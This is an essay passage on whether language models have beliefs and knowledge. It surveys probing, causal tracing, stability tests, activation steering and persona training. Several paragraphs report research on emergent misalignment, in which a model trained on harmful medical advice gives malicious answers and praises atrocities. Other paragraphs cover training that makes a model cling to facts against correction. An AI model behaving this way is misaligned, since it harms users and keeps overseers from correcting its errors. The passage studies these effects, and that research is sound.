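Saynova and colleagues built test sets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models to separate recall from guessing. They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question. The "exact recall" set contains confident, correct predictions about well-known subjects, with no sign of a shortcut such as inferring the answer from the subject's name. The "heuristics" set contains confident predictions about people with invented names, whose birthplaces no model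 could have memorised. They also collected unconfident guesses and ordinary text that states no fact.

They then used causal tracing, as Teplica and colleagues did, to look for the source of each answer by disturbing and restoring activations. In exact recall, the middle layers at the last token of the name mattered most. For heuristics, no single location was decisive, and guesses depended on late layers at the end of the prompt. A small network trained on the traces identified which of the four cases each trace came from 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

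Accuracy does not reveal these differences. In a standard set of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues judged that the model probably relied on heuristics for 510 and that 365 were too obscure for it to have memorised. But causal tracing would not detect the mix-up with Lagerlöf, because there the model recalls something it has stored, and the error is in the text it learned from.

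### Four candidates for the missing ingredient

Philosophers disagree about what a true belief needs in order to be knowledge. The table applies four proposals to the two Lindgren cases.

| Proposal | What it requires | Guess from the name | Mix-up with Lagerlöf | Evidence needed beyond a probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Good grounds for the belief | Weak grounds | Knowledge | The training text or reasoning behind the belief |
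| Reliability | A process that mostly produces true beliefs | Depends on how often such guesses are right | Probably knowledge | A causal trace, and the accuracy of the same process elsewhere |
| Sensitivity | The believer would not hold the belief if it were false | Not knowledge | Not knowledge | Retraining on altered text |
| Intellectual virtue | The believer is right because of their own competence | Not knowledge | Not knowledge | A causal trace, and a reason to credit the success to competence |

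Training-data attribution, which looks for the training examples behind a prediction, could supply the grounds that justify a model's belief. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) tested such methods by training a model on invented facts, so that the right examples were known in advance. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that the examples that state a fact are often not those that most affect the model's prediction. The training data could therefore contain a correct biography of Lindgren that has little effect on the model's answer. Philosophers likewise distinguish having good grounds for a belief from holding it because of those grounds, so an attribution study would have to show both.

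A model's confidence may not be a reliable sign that it has good grounds, though treating it as one would be easier. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this by giving two OpenAI models from 2024 "coincidental" evidence, which reaches the right answer through a guess, a vague memory or faulty working. On mathematical word problems, GPT-3.5's stated confidence was 0.74 without evidence, 0.99 with faulty working that ended in the right answer, and 1.00 with correct working. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence does not reflect how unreliable such evidence is. The results on science questions support this conclusion less well, because GPT-3.5's stated confidence was 0.94 with proper evidence but 0.84 with coincidental evidence, about the same as with none.

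Whether a process looks reliable depends on how broadly we describe it, and philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description the generality problem. Suppose a model guesses birthplaces from names, and is right 95% of the time for Swedish-sounding names but 60% of the time for names in general. The process behind its guess about Lindgren looks reliable only under the narrower description. A causal trace helps by showing which answers the model computes in a similar way, but researchers still have to decide how similar two computations must be to count as the same process.

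**Sensitivity.** Robert Nozick proposed that someone knows φ only if they would not have believed φ had it been false. If Lindgren had been born in Denmark under the same name, a model that guesses from names would still answer "Sweden". So would the model that learned from the muddled biography, since that text would still describe Lagerlöf's birth. Researchers could test this by changing Lindgren's birthplace in every text that would have been different, retraining the model and asking again. This is expensive for a large model. A rough substitute is to add altered documents after training, as in the experiments with implanted facts, but this shows only whether the model's beliefs follow the text.

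Sensitivity is harder to satisfy for facts that can change after training, as in the Lincoln example. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) compares two sources for the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated instrument would give a different number if the sample contained a different amount of lead, while a text-only model may produce "3.2" because it suits the genre.

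Nozick's condition also conflicts with the distribution axiom for knowledge. A model's belief that Toronto is in Canada may well be sensitive. If Toronto is in Canada, then it is not a foreign city that forged documents place in Canada. But the model's belief in this consequence is not sensitive, because if Toronto were such a city, the forged documents would have led the model to believe that it was not. On Nozick's account, the model knows the premise and the implication but not the conclusion. Anyone who adopts sensitivity therefore has to give up S4 and S5, which both include the axiom.

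**Intellectual virtue.** Ernest Sosa distinguishes success through competence from success by luck. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the distinction to a model that recommended a change to a computer program. The change made the program faster, but not by reducing failed memory look-ups, which was the model's explanation. The paper treats this success as luck, but it may have come from competence, because a model's explanation need not describe how it reached its recommendation. The model could have recognised a kind of program that usually benefits from the change and then given the wrong reason. A causal trace is therefore better evidence of competence than an explanation.

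### Five definitions of knowledge for language models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into definitions for language models and asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers, how much they agreed with each. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

| The model knows φ if | Philosopher credited | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
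|---|---|---|---|
| φ is true and the model believes⁺ it | Sartwell | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| φ is true, believed and justified | Nozick | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| φ is in its "knowledge bank" | Williamson | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| φ is true and believed, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Zagzebski | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| The model believes φ, and this helps it to make correct predictions | Austin | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

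The groups differed more over whether language models know anything at present. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. Asked whether such models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, and only about 38 were computer scientists, so each computer scientist accounts for more than two and a half percentage points of that group's results.

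"Believes⁺" is a technical term with three conditions.

1. The model believes φ, meaning that it has high confidence in φ compared with the alternatives.
2. It believes every ψ that φ implies.
3. It believes no ψ that implies ¬φ.

The second condition brings back logical omniscience in an extreme form. Every statement implies every logical truth, so if there is even one logical truth that a model does not believe, the model does not believe⁺ anything and, by the first definition, knows nothing. Crispin Sartwell requires much less in the passage Fierro and colleagues quote, where he says only that nobody can believe a mathematical conjecture without having *some* related beliefs.

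To illustrate the definitions, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. They combined the last two answers into "Platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not", which implies that platypuses are not mammals. They conclude that the third condition fails, so by the first definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals.

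This verdict is too harsh. The model never endorsed the combined statement, and neither half alone implies that platypuses are not mammals. The verdict therefore depends on the assumption that anyone who believes two statements also believes their conjunction, which leads to a contradiction in the preface paradox. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is also normally a generalisation that allows exceptions. When asked to explain step by step, the model described monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, as mammals that lay eggs.

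Fierro and colleagues count the model as having justified knowledge because the steps of that explanation were correct. But the model had already answered without the explanation, and correct reasoning written afterwards does not show what the answer was based on. The model also counts as knowing by the predictive definition, since the rule that mammals do not lay eggs holds for nearly all mammals.

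Several of the definitions differ from the views of the philosophers they cite.

- **Nozick** did not define knowledge as justified true belief. His own account replaces justification with sensitivity. Fierro and colleagues also write that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition, but Gettier's paper appeared 18 years before Nozick published his account, and its targets included Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer.
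- **Williamson** holds that only truths can be known. The "knowledge bank" definition does not require truth, and the paper's formal version drops factivity explicitly. On its most extreme reading, a model knows whatever it outputs. The 84% of philosophers who rejected the definition were therefore not rejecting Williamson's view.
- **Linda Zagzebski** requires the believer to reach the truth *because of* an act of virtue. In her example, a conscientious judge convicts a man on fabricated evidence, but someone has secretly swapped the accused for the real killer. The judge's belief is true and well motivated, so it would count as knowledge by the definition in the table, although Zagzebski designed the case to show that it should not.
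- **J. L. Austin**'s essay is largely about what speakers take on when they say "I know", which he compares to making a promise. The test of predictive accuracy owes more to Fierro and colleagues than to him.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

All four candidates require evidence about a model's training or computation that is hard to collect. It is easier to measure a belief's stability, meaning whether it survives when something around it changes, and Plato's *Meno* offers a reason to think that stability might indicate knowledge. Socrates compares true opinions to statues that run away unless someone ties them down, and says that they become knowledge once a person has worked out the reason for them. On this view stability results from justification, so the question is whether it can have other causes.

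The modern theory of stability is an account of rational belief, not of knowledge. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, strengthens the threshold rule. On his view, the probability of φ must stay above the threshold t even after the believer takes into account any statement χ that they do not disbelieve:

P(φ | χ) > t for every χ such that ¬B¬χ

Suppose a model gives an author a 0.40 chance of having been born in Sweden, 0.35 in Norway and 0.25 in Denmark. With t = 0.5, the threshold rule says to believe all three of these statements:

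- "Sweden or Norway" (0.75)
- "Sweden or Denmark" (0.65)
- "Norway or Denmark" (0.60)

They cannot all be true, and Leitgeb's condition keeps only one. If the model learned "Norway or Denmark", the probability of "Sweden or Denmark" would drop to 0.25/0.60, or 0.42, so that belief is unstable. "Norway or Denmark" fails in the same way if the model learns "Sweden or Denmark". But the probability of "Sweden or Norway" never falls below 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, so the model may believe it and everything that follows from it. In general, all of a believer's stable beliefs follow from one strongest belief, which is how the theory preserves the distribution axiom.

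The result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities, as the philosopher Staffel notes in discussing Leitgeb's theory. Suppose Norway is divided into five equally likely regions with probability 0.07 each. If the model then learned "the first region or Denmark", the probability of "Sweden or Norway" would drop to 0.07/0.32, or about 0.22. The belief is no longer stable, although dividing Norway did not change the probabilities of the three countries. A language model does not come with a list of possibilities, so the researchers' choice of test statements partly determines which beliefs count as stable.

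### Four ways to measure stability

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with another group of statements relabelled as true. They did this for 16 open models, using statements about cities, medicines and word definitions. A "retraction" is a true statement that the first probe accepted and the second rejected. The table gives retractions as a share of all true test statements.

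| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with invented names | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Statements from well-known fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random activations | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

They conclude that unfamiliar content destabilises beliefs most. For cities, however, the invented statements had little more effect than random numbers. The models and their activations did not change, so the retractions show how close true statements lie to invented ones in activation space. This closeness concerns how easily a probe's boundary moves, which may differ from how easily the model's beliefs would change.

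They also tested behaviour by putting 100 of the invented statements in the prompt before each question. Retractions were then 36.3% for cities, 27.1% for medicines and 21.4% for definitions, or about 59%, 66% and 53% of the statements the models had accepted at first. Some of these retractions may be due to the length of the prompt, since there was no comparison prompt of 100 ordinary sentences.

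*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* comes closer to Leitgeb's theory. For each statement φ that a model believes, Dies and colleagues used their probes for conditionals to estimate P(φ | χ) for every other statement χ that the model does not disbelieve. The stability of φ is the share of statements χ for which this estimate stays above the threshold. In the typical model, stability averaged 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. The probe's score for φ alone predicted less than half of the variation in stability.

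To see whether stability affects behaviour, they paired beliefs with similar scores but different stability and challenged the models three times in conversation. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic. The differences were small, and in 24 of the 36 the confidence interval included zero. This may be partly because the measure gives every χ equal weight. Most statements about other cities have no bearing on whether Oslo is in Norway, so a belief could score 0.99 and still fail on the one relevant statement.

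Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, chose related facts deliberately. They took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. They then collected about eight neighbouring facts for each of 2,000 questions and defined

neighbour consistency = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

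where p₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the same for the neighbours. If the model always gets the main question right and gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, the result is √0.36, or 0.6.

Among questions that the models always answered correctly, answers were more stable when neighbour consistency was high. When a single piece of misleading context simulated peer pressure, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the most consistent 35% of questions and by 28.8% on the least consistent 35%. The three other models showed similar gaps. But the consistency formula counts correct answers, so a model with a perfectly coherent set of false beliefs would score zero. The measure therefore cannot show whether stable beliefs tend to be true.

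*Is This Your Final Answer?* avoids this by comparing a model's answers only with one another. It puts a harmless sentence before a question and measures how far the distribution of answers shifts. For example, a question about a singer's record might follow a remark that artists may release records at any time. Smaller shifts predicted correct answers with an average AUROC across 16 models of 0.917 on simple arithmetic problems and 0.823 on hard factual questions, but only 0.597 on school statistics questions. The models gave stable wrong answers to many of the statistics questions.

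### Stable and false

Stability is evidence of truth only if true beliefs are stable more often than false ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of true to false, given stability = prior odds × P(stable | true) / P(stable | false)

Suppose four in five of a model's beliefs are true, and that 90% of its true beliefs and 30% of its false ones are stable. If a belief passes a stability test, the odds that it is true rise from 4:1 to 12:1. If false beliefs were as stable as true ones, passing the test would not change the odds. Researchers create something close to this second situation when they implant a plausible falsehood through thousands of documents.

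Ordinary training also produces stable errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats whenever researchers resample it. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, while inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models. Suppose a small model makes 30 errors, of which 10 are consistent, and a large one makes 12, of which 10 are consistent. Checking for consistency would expose 20 of the small model's errors but only 2 of the large model's.

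Xu and colleagues' training method shows even more directly that stability can exist without justification. They took 100 facts that Qwen-2.5-32B had got wrong, taught it the answers, and then trained it to give the same answers whatever context came before the question. The model's accuracy under misleading context was 60.6%, compared with about 33% for the better of two ordinary methods. Training for consistency gave the model no new reason to accept the facts, and it would have worked on falsehoods too. Xu and colleagues warn that it could protect incorrect information against correction.

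A belief can also be well founded but unstable. A model may have learned a fact from excellent sources and still give it up when several other agents disagree, as a well-informed person might among confident colleagues. Stability therefore measures how firmly a model is committed to a claim, whether or not it has good grounds for it. The name-based guesses in Saynova and colleagues' test sets were stable in this sense, since they had to survive paraphrasing to be included, even though they were only guesses.

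Comparing models may catch some stable errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that different models often make different consistent errors, and that a probe detects these errors much better when it also uses a second model's activations. This check must meet Reynolds's condition that the second source not simply repeat the first one's mistake. Many models learn from the same web pages, so a second model may well have picked up the same misconception, and its agreement would then make the error look better supported than it is.

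## Does the model act on what the probe reads?

A probe could satisfy every axiom and still read something that the model computes but doesn't use. Most accounts of belief relate it to action, but the axioms for B and K relate beliefs only to the facts and to other beliefs. If Zoe wanted to catch a train but strolled up to the station at noon, we would doubt that she had believed it left at nine.

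Suppose a model's activations have two entries, which are (1, 1) for true sentences and (−1, −1) for false ones. One probe reads the first entry and another reads the second. They agree on every sentence's score, so they satisfy the same axioms. But suppose the model's later layers use only the second entry, and the model answers "true" when it is positive. Changing the second entry from −1 to 1 then reverses the answer, while changing the first has no effect. Comparing the probes' scores can't reveal that the model acts only on the second entry. Researchers have to change the activations and see how the model responds.

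### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Nearest axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about statements on which the model should have true beliefs | None (factivity would require it to be right every time) |
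| Coherence | Beliefs are roughly consistent, or credences roughly obey the probability axioms, including for compound and reworded sentences | Consistency and the distribution axiom |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works for every subject | None |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output | None |

Coherence requires slightly more than the logic does. In KD45, logically equivalent statements have the same status, but "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" are equivalent only because of what "left" and "right" mean. Herrmann and Levinstein want a probe to treat these alike too. Uniformity has no axiom because logicians assume it when they write the same B in front of every statement. In a network, truth about cities and truth about numbers might lie along different directions, and a probe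 for one would then be useless for the other. The standards include neither the introspection axioms nor opinionatedness.

Herrmann and Levinstein make accuracy a requirement for belief, which is odd because beliefs can be false. A philosopher might instead ask whether the model's beliefs are reasonable given its training data, which is close to asking whether they are justified. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that this position is tenable but give two reasons for choosing accuracy. The first is practical, since it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. The second is that they want beliefs to explain why models perform so well, and true beliefs lead to success in a way that merely reasonable ones do not.

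The practical reason does not apply to implanted facts, because researchers know which falsehood the model's evidence supports. A probe that correctly reads the resulting false belief scores lower on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein partly allow for this, saying that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially written data.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had earlier proposed criteria for deciding when a probe has found a grammatical feature, such as whether a noun is plural. One is that the activations must be able to misrepresent the feature, which is the opposite of factivity. Herrmann and Levinstein agree but see no need for a separate criterion, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

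Whether a model uses what a probe reads is easier to test for grammar than for belief. If someone edits the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should switch from "are" to "is". Editing a belief gives no such simple prediction, because what a believer does also depends on what they want. For example, more true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would say different things.

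Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a test in which a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model starts to recommend the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. The advice should get worse in the particular way that the false belief would explain.

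### Shifting the activation

Marks and Tegmark carried out an early version of such a test in 2023. To find where in the network to intervene, they gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far this moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Three groups of activations mattered: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to write its answer. The second group seemed to represent whether the whole statement was true.

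They then shifted the activations in the middle group along a truth direction. They scaled each direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The directions came from statements about cities or numbers, but the test used translations of Spanish words, so success could not depend on the topic of the training data.

To measure the effect, let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements shifted towards true,

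effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the second figure to 0.59, the effect is 1.19/1.4, or 0.85. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled the true ones.

| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
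|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| City statements | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first two rows are a real case like the example with two entries. The probes classified the Spanish translations about equally well, but in the 13B model one direction had several times the effect of the other. A probe's accuracy is therefore little evidence of how much the model uses the direction the probe reads.

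The last row casts doubt on the claim that these shifts changed the model's view of what is true. Marks and Tegmark learned that direction from text that states no facts, by comparing passages that end in a likely word with passages that end in an unlikely one. It did badly as a probe on many sets of true and false statements, but shifting activations along it still reversed many of the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest the shifts may have worked because true translations are also much more probable as text, with a correlation of 0.95, but they leave the question open. A shift that changes the output shows that the direction has influence, but not what the direction represents.

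This test also looked only at how the model labeled the sentence, and a model might use one representation to answer "Is this true?" and another to decide whether to take an umbrella. The shift may also push activations to places that no ordinary sentence would produce, where later layers respond unusually. Adding a direction shows only that the model *can* respond to it, so it would be useful to also remove the direction and see what the model can no longer do.

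Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results, and on single attention heads, the separate units within a layer that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training the probes on varied data gave truth directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results for single heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some functionalist theories, which identify a belief by the role it plays.

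Their weakest result was for coherence, the only standard that corresponds to axioms of KD45. If this result holds up, models may have something that guides their behaviour as a belief would but only loosely follows the usual logic of belief. The same is true of human beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a model's beliefs be coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful.

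### Taking back an answer

Yang and Jia looked at whether a model that has just given a wrong answer takes it back without being asked, which is a more natural behaviour than labelling sentences. They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted elsewhere, like the one about Hillary Clinton, so it should have been able to retract all of them. But on questions about people's birthplaces and professions, Llama-3.1-8B retracted only 26% of these answers, and two other models of similar size retracted 11% and 13%.

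The probe's scores predicted these retractions, but a prediction could reflect a common cause. So Yang and Jia intervened. They computed a difference-of-means direction, v, from the probe's training questions, which had nothing to do with retraction. They then changed the activation at the last token of the model's answer and left the rest of the text alone:

h′ = h ± αv

where α sets the strength. When they shifted the activation towards "wrong", the models took back more than 70% of their answers. When they shifted it towards "right", the rate fell almost to zero.

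The shift worked partly by changing whether the model continued after its answer. Without the shift, Llama stopped right after its answer in 74% of cases. A shift towards "right" raised this to 99%, and a shift towards "wrong" lowered it to 0.2%, because the model went on to mention the person's birthplace or profession, which revealed the conflict. To test whether the shift had any other effect, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer, which forced the model to continue.

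| Llama-3.1-8B, after adding "is" | Wrong answers retracted | Retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 57% | 83% |
| Shift towards "wrong" | 97% | 50% |
| Shift towards "right" | 32% | 98% |

About half of the answers in this set were right, so when only 50% of retractions are justified, the model is taking back right answers nearly as often as wrong ones. It acted on the state that Yang and Jia gave it, whether or not that state matched the facts or the information it had stored. We would expect this of a belief but not of knowledge.

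Yang and Jia have some evidence that v does more than make the model more likely to write "not". In attention, weights determine how much a token draws on each earlier token, and value vectors determine what it takes from them. When Yang and Jia copied only the value vectors for the last token of the answer from a shifted run into an unshifted one, the model retracted 98% of its wrong answers. When they instead copied the weights of the 48 most affected heads, it retracted 59%, hardly more than with no shift at all. So the shift acted mainly by changing how the model represented its answer for later tokens to read.

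The probe was not simply detecting uncertainty either. Three uncertainty measures, based on token probabilities or on agreement among repeated answers, predicted retraction little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.505 and 0.533.

Some of the evidence also concerns performance, which Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires. Yang and Jia took mathematical word problems in which Llama had made a mistake partway through, and shifted its activation towards "wrong" at the mistake. In 20% of these cases the model corrected itself and reached the right final answer. They also trained Llama to say whether each of its answers was correct. After this training, the original probe's readings matched the facts better, and shifting activations along the original direction still controlled retraction. The training had apparently made the momentary belief more accurate without replacing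 the mechanism that acts on it.

The shifts were tuned by hand, on ten wrong answers, to be strong enough to work but weak enough to keep the text natural. Stronger shifts made models produce odd text, such as "nor" straight after a name. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, probes still predicted retraction better than correctness, though less well than in the small models.

Retracting is still a verbal act, whereas *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies agents that move around a simple grid. It distinguishes the information an agent represents from what the agent reports and what it does, and changes either the agent's written reasoning or its activations to see which affects its choice of action.

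### Whose belief does the probe read?

When a model plays Darwin, it has to keep track of what Darwin believed to write his lines. A logic for several believers would give each one an operator, say B_m for the model and B_d for Darwin. B_d φ and B_m ¬φ can both be true, and each set of beliefs can satisfy KD45. The same problem arose in the earlier example of Alice, where some probes found her opinions instead of the model's own.

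When a model plays a character such as Darwin, the character's beliefs determine most of what the model says. So guiding the output doesn't make a belief the model's own. A better test is whether the model keeps a claim when the situation gives the model a reason to drop it.

Sturgeon and colleagues combined such tests with a truth probe. They used 15 personas, ten historical figures and five general types from a period. For each persona, they wrote 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but which the character would have accepted, such as Darwin's claim about the aether. They compared these with 120 "era-false" statements on matching topics, which are false and which the character would have rejected. Both kinds should score higher if a persona makes the model more accepting of falsehoods in general, but only the era-believed statements should if the model takes on the character's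 beliefs.

The experiments gave a model a persona in several ways. The lightest were a prompt that described the character and a list of questions and answers about the character's life. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character. Character training started from a short written account of the character's voice and worldview. Another model wrote replies that followed this account, and the original model was trained to prefer those replies to its own. Finally, it was trained on descriptions of itself written in character.

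For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment. These models were trained on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, and became malicious on unrelated subjects. The misaligned Llama 3.3 70B gave malicious answers to 6% of open-ended questions, compared with none before this training.

To test how firmly a model held a claim, they put the claim into the model's earlier reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B. Probe scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

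| Training | False statements probed | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Era-believed | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | Era-believed | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | Denials of atrocities and praise for those who committed them | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, statements that were believed in the character's era but are false now averaged 0.43, still on the false side of the midpoint, while statements that were accepted then and are true now averaged 0.86. When challenged, the models often took back a claim about the aether but kept speaking as Darwin. They defended the character's true beliefs 65% of the time, so they were not giving in to every challenge. The models seem to have been playing the character without believing its false claims.

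The persona still had some effect on the scores, which under every method fell less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones. With prompting and persona fine-tuning, this was true for all 15 personas. Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction that separates era-believed from era-false statements, and it was almost at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). So the model seems to represent what the character would accept separately from what is true, and a truth probe mostly reads the latter.

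The last row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the rise of 0.28 concerns statements about atrocities, which no persona was tested on, and the rate of defence comes from 390 statements on 13 subjects. The figure for character training is also uncertain. Sturgeon and colleagues give 0.124 in one place as the rise in score and in another as the gap between era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30. At layer 56, where they measured emergent misalignment, that gap is 0.201, so character training may be closer to emergent misalignment than it appears in the table.

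A long conversation can change a probe's scores much more than a short prompt can. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed finished conversations to a Gemma model, which had not written them, and tracked the probe's scores for factual questions along the way. In one, an AI system begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Scores for general questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions related to the conversation reversed, so that the probe now scored the factual answers as false.

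It is hard to tell from the reversal whether the model's beliefs changed. The conversation might have changed them temporarily, as a prompt with false premises can. Or the probe might have switched from tracking the model's beliefs to tracking those of the character it was playing in the conversation. Both would produce the same scores, so researchers would need to test whether the model still relied on the new answers on a task where it no longer played that character.

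### Why character training changes behaviour more than the probe reading

Character training made models defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but with a smaller rise in the probe's score. This is probably partly because the training teaches the model to prefer replies that fit the character, and defending the existence of the aether when experts disagree fits Darwin very well. The training doesn't require the model to treat the aether as real for any other purpose. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly hypothesize that lighter role-play as Darwin mostly retrieves a character the model already learned from its training text, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's underlying worldview.

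The rate of defence is also an imperfect measure of belief. The misaligned Llama defended its falsehoods 56% of the time but ordinary truths only 35% of the time. Some of this difference probably comes from a readiness to argue about particular subjects, which training can increase directly. If defence depended only on belief, the model would have to believe malicious falsehoods more firmly than plain facts, which seems less likely.

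The original probe may also miss some changes in belief. Character training moved the truth direction, so that the new direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the original, compared with 0.82 after persona fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each model. Modern truths that the character would have rejected scored as less true than before on the new probes, but not on the original one. In conversation, the models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Character training may therefore have changed some of the models' beliefs, but the estimate of how many depends on which probe is used.

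Within a single persona, models were more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores. They defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, so the probe score leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

### Likelihood, superficial beliefs and the doubts about belief itself

Sturgeon and colleagues caution that a probe may track likelihood instead of belief. This is especially relevant to era-believed claims, because they trained the probes on plain factual statements, while these claims are falsehoods that once sounded right and appear in many old books. The small rise after persona fine-tuning is some evidence against this, since training on 300 answers in Darwin's voice should make Darwin's opinions more likely as text. But emergent misalignment also makes a model more likely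 to write malicious sentences, so likelihood could explain some of the rise in that case. Intervening on the model does not rule this out, because Marks and Tegmark could change a model's answers with a direction learned from likelihood alone.

Another way to look for belief is to ignore activations and ask what a model's choices reveal. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had eight versions of four models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. For each model and theme they fitted the formula

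log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

where each d is option A's level on an attribute minus option B's, and each β measures how much the attribute matters to the model. Suppose β is 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety, and β₀ is zero. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels worse on safety, and the drugs are equal otherwise, the log-odds are 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The formula predicts drug B and identifies safety as the reason.

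The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute that the models named as most important matched the formula's only 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", meaning that the choices follow a stable pattern that the model can only partly describe. They take the idea from philosophers who hold that belief depends on how one tends to behave, regardless of what happens internally.

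Some of the mismatch may come from the formula, which got about a fifth of the choices wrong. A model might weigh safety more heavily when efficacy is low, and the formula can't capture that because it adds up separate terms. The formula also recovers something closer to a priority than to a belief, since two models can agree on every fact even if only one puts safety first. Still, the result is a reason to check a probe against what a model does as well as the reasons it gives.

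Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion by studying behaviour. They infer a hidden belief and test how well it predicts a model's outputs. They find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that the predictions generally improve as models become more capable. Like Chalmers's quasi-beliefs, these beliefs are attributed because they make sense of behaviour, so they need not correspond to any one direction in the activations.

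Others deny that a language model could have beliefs at all. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do that. A model might likewise represent what is true because that helps it predict text. Their reply shows that a language model could have beliefs, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does.

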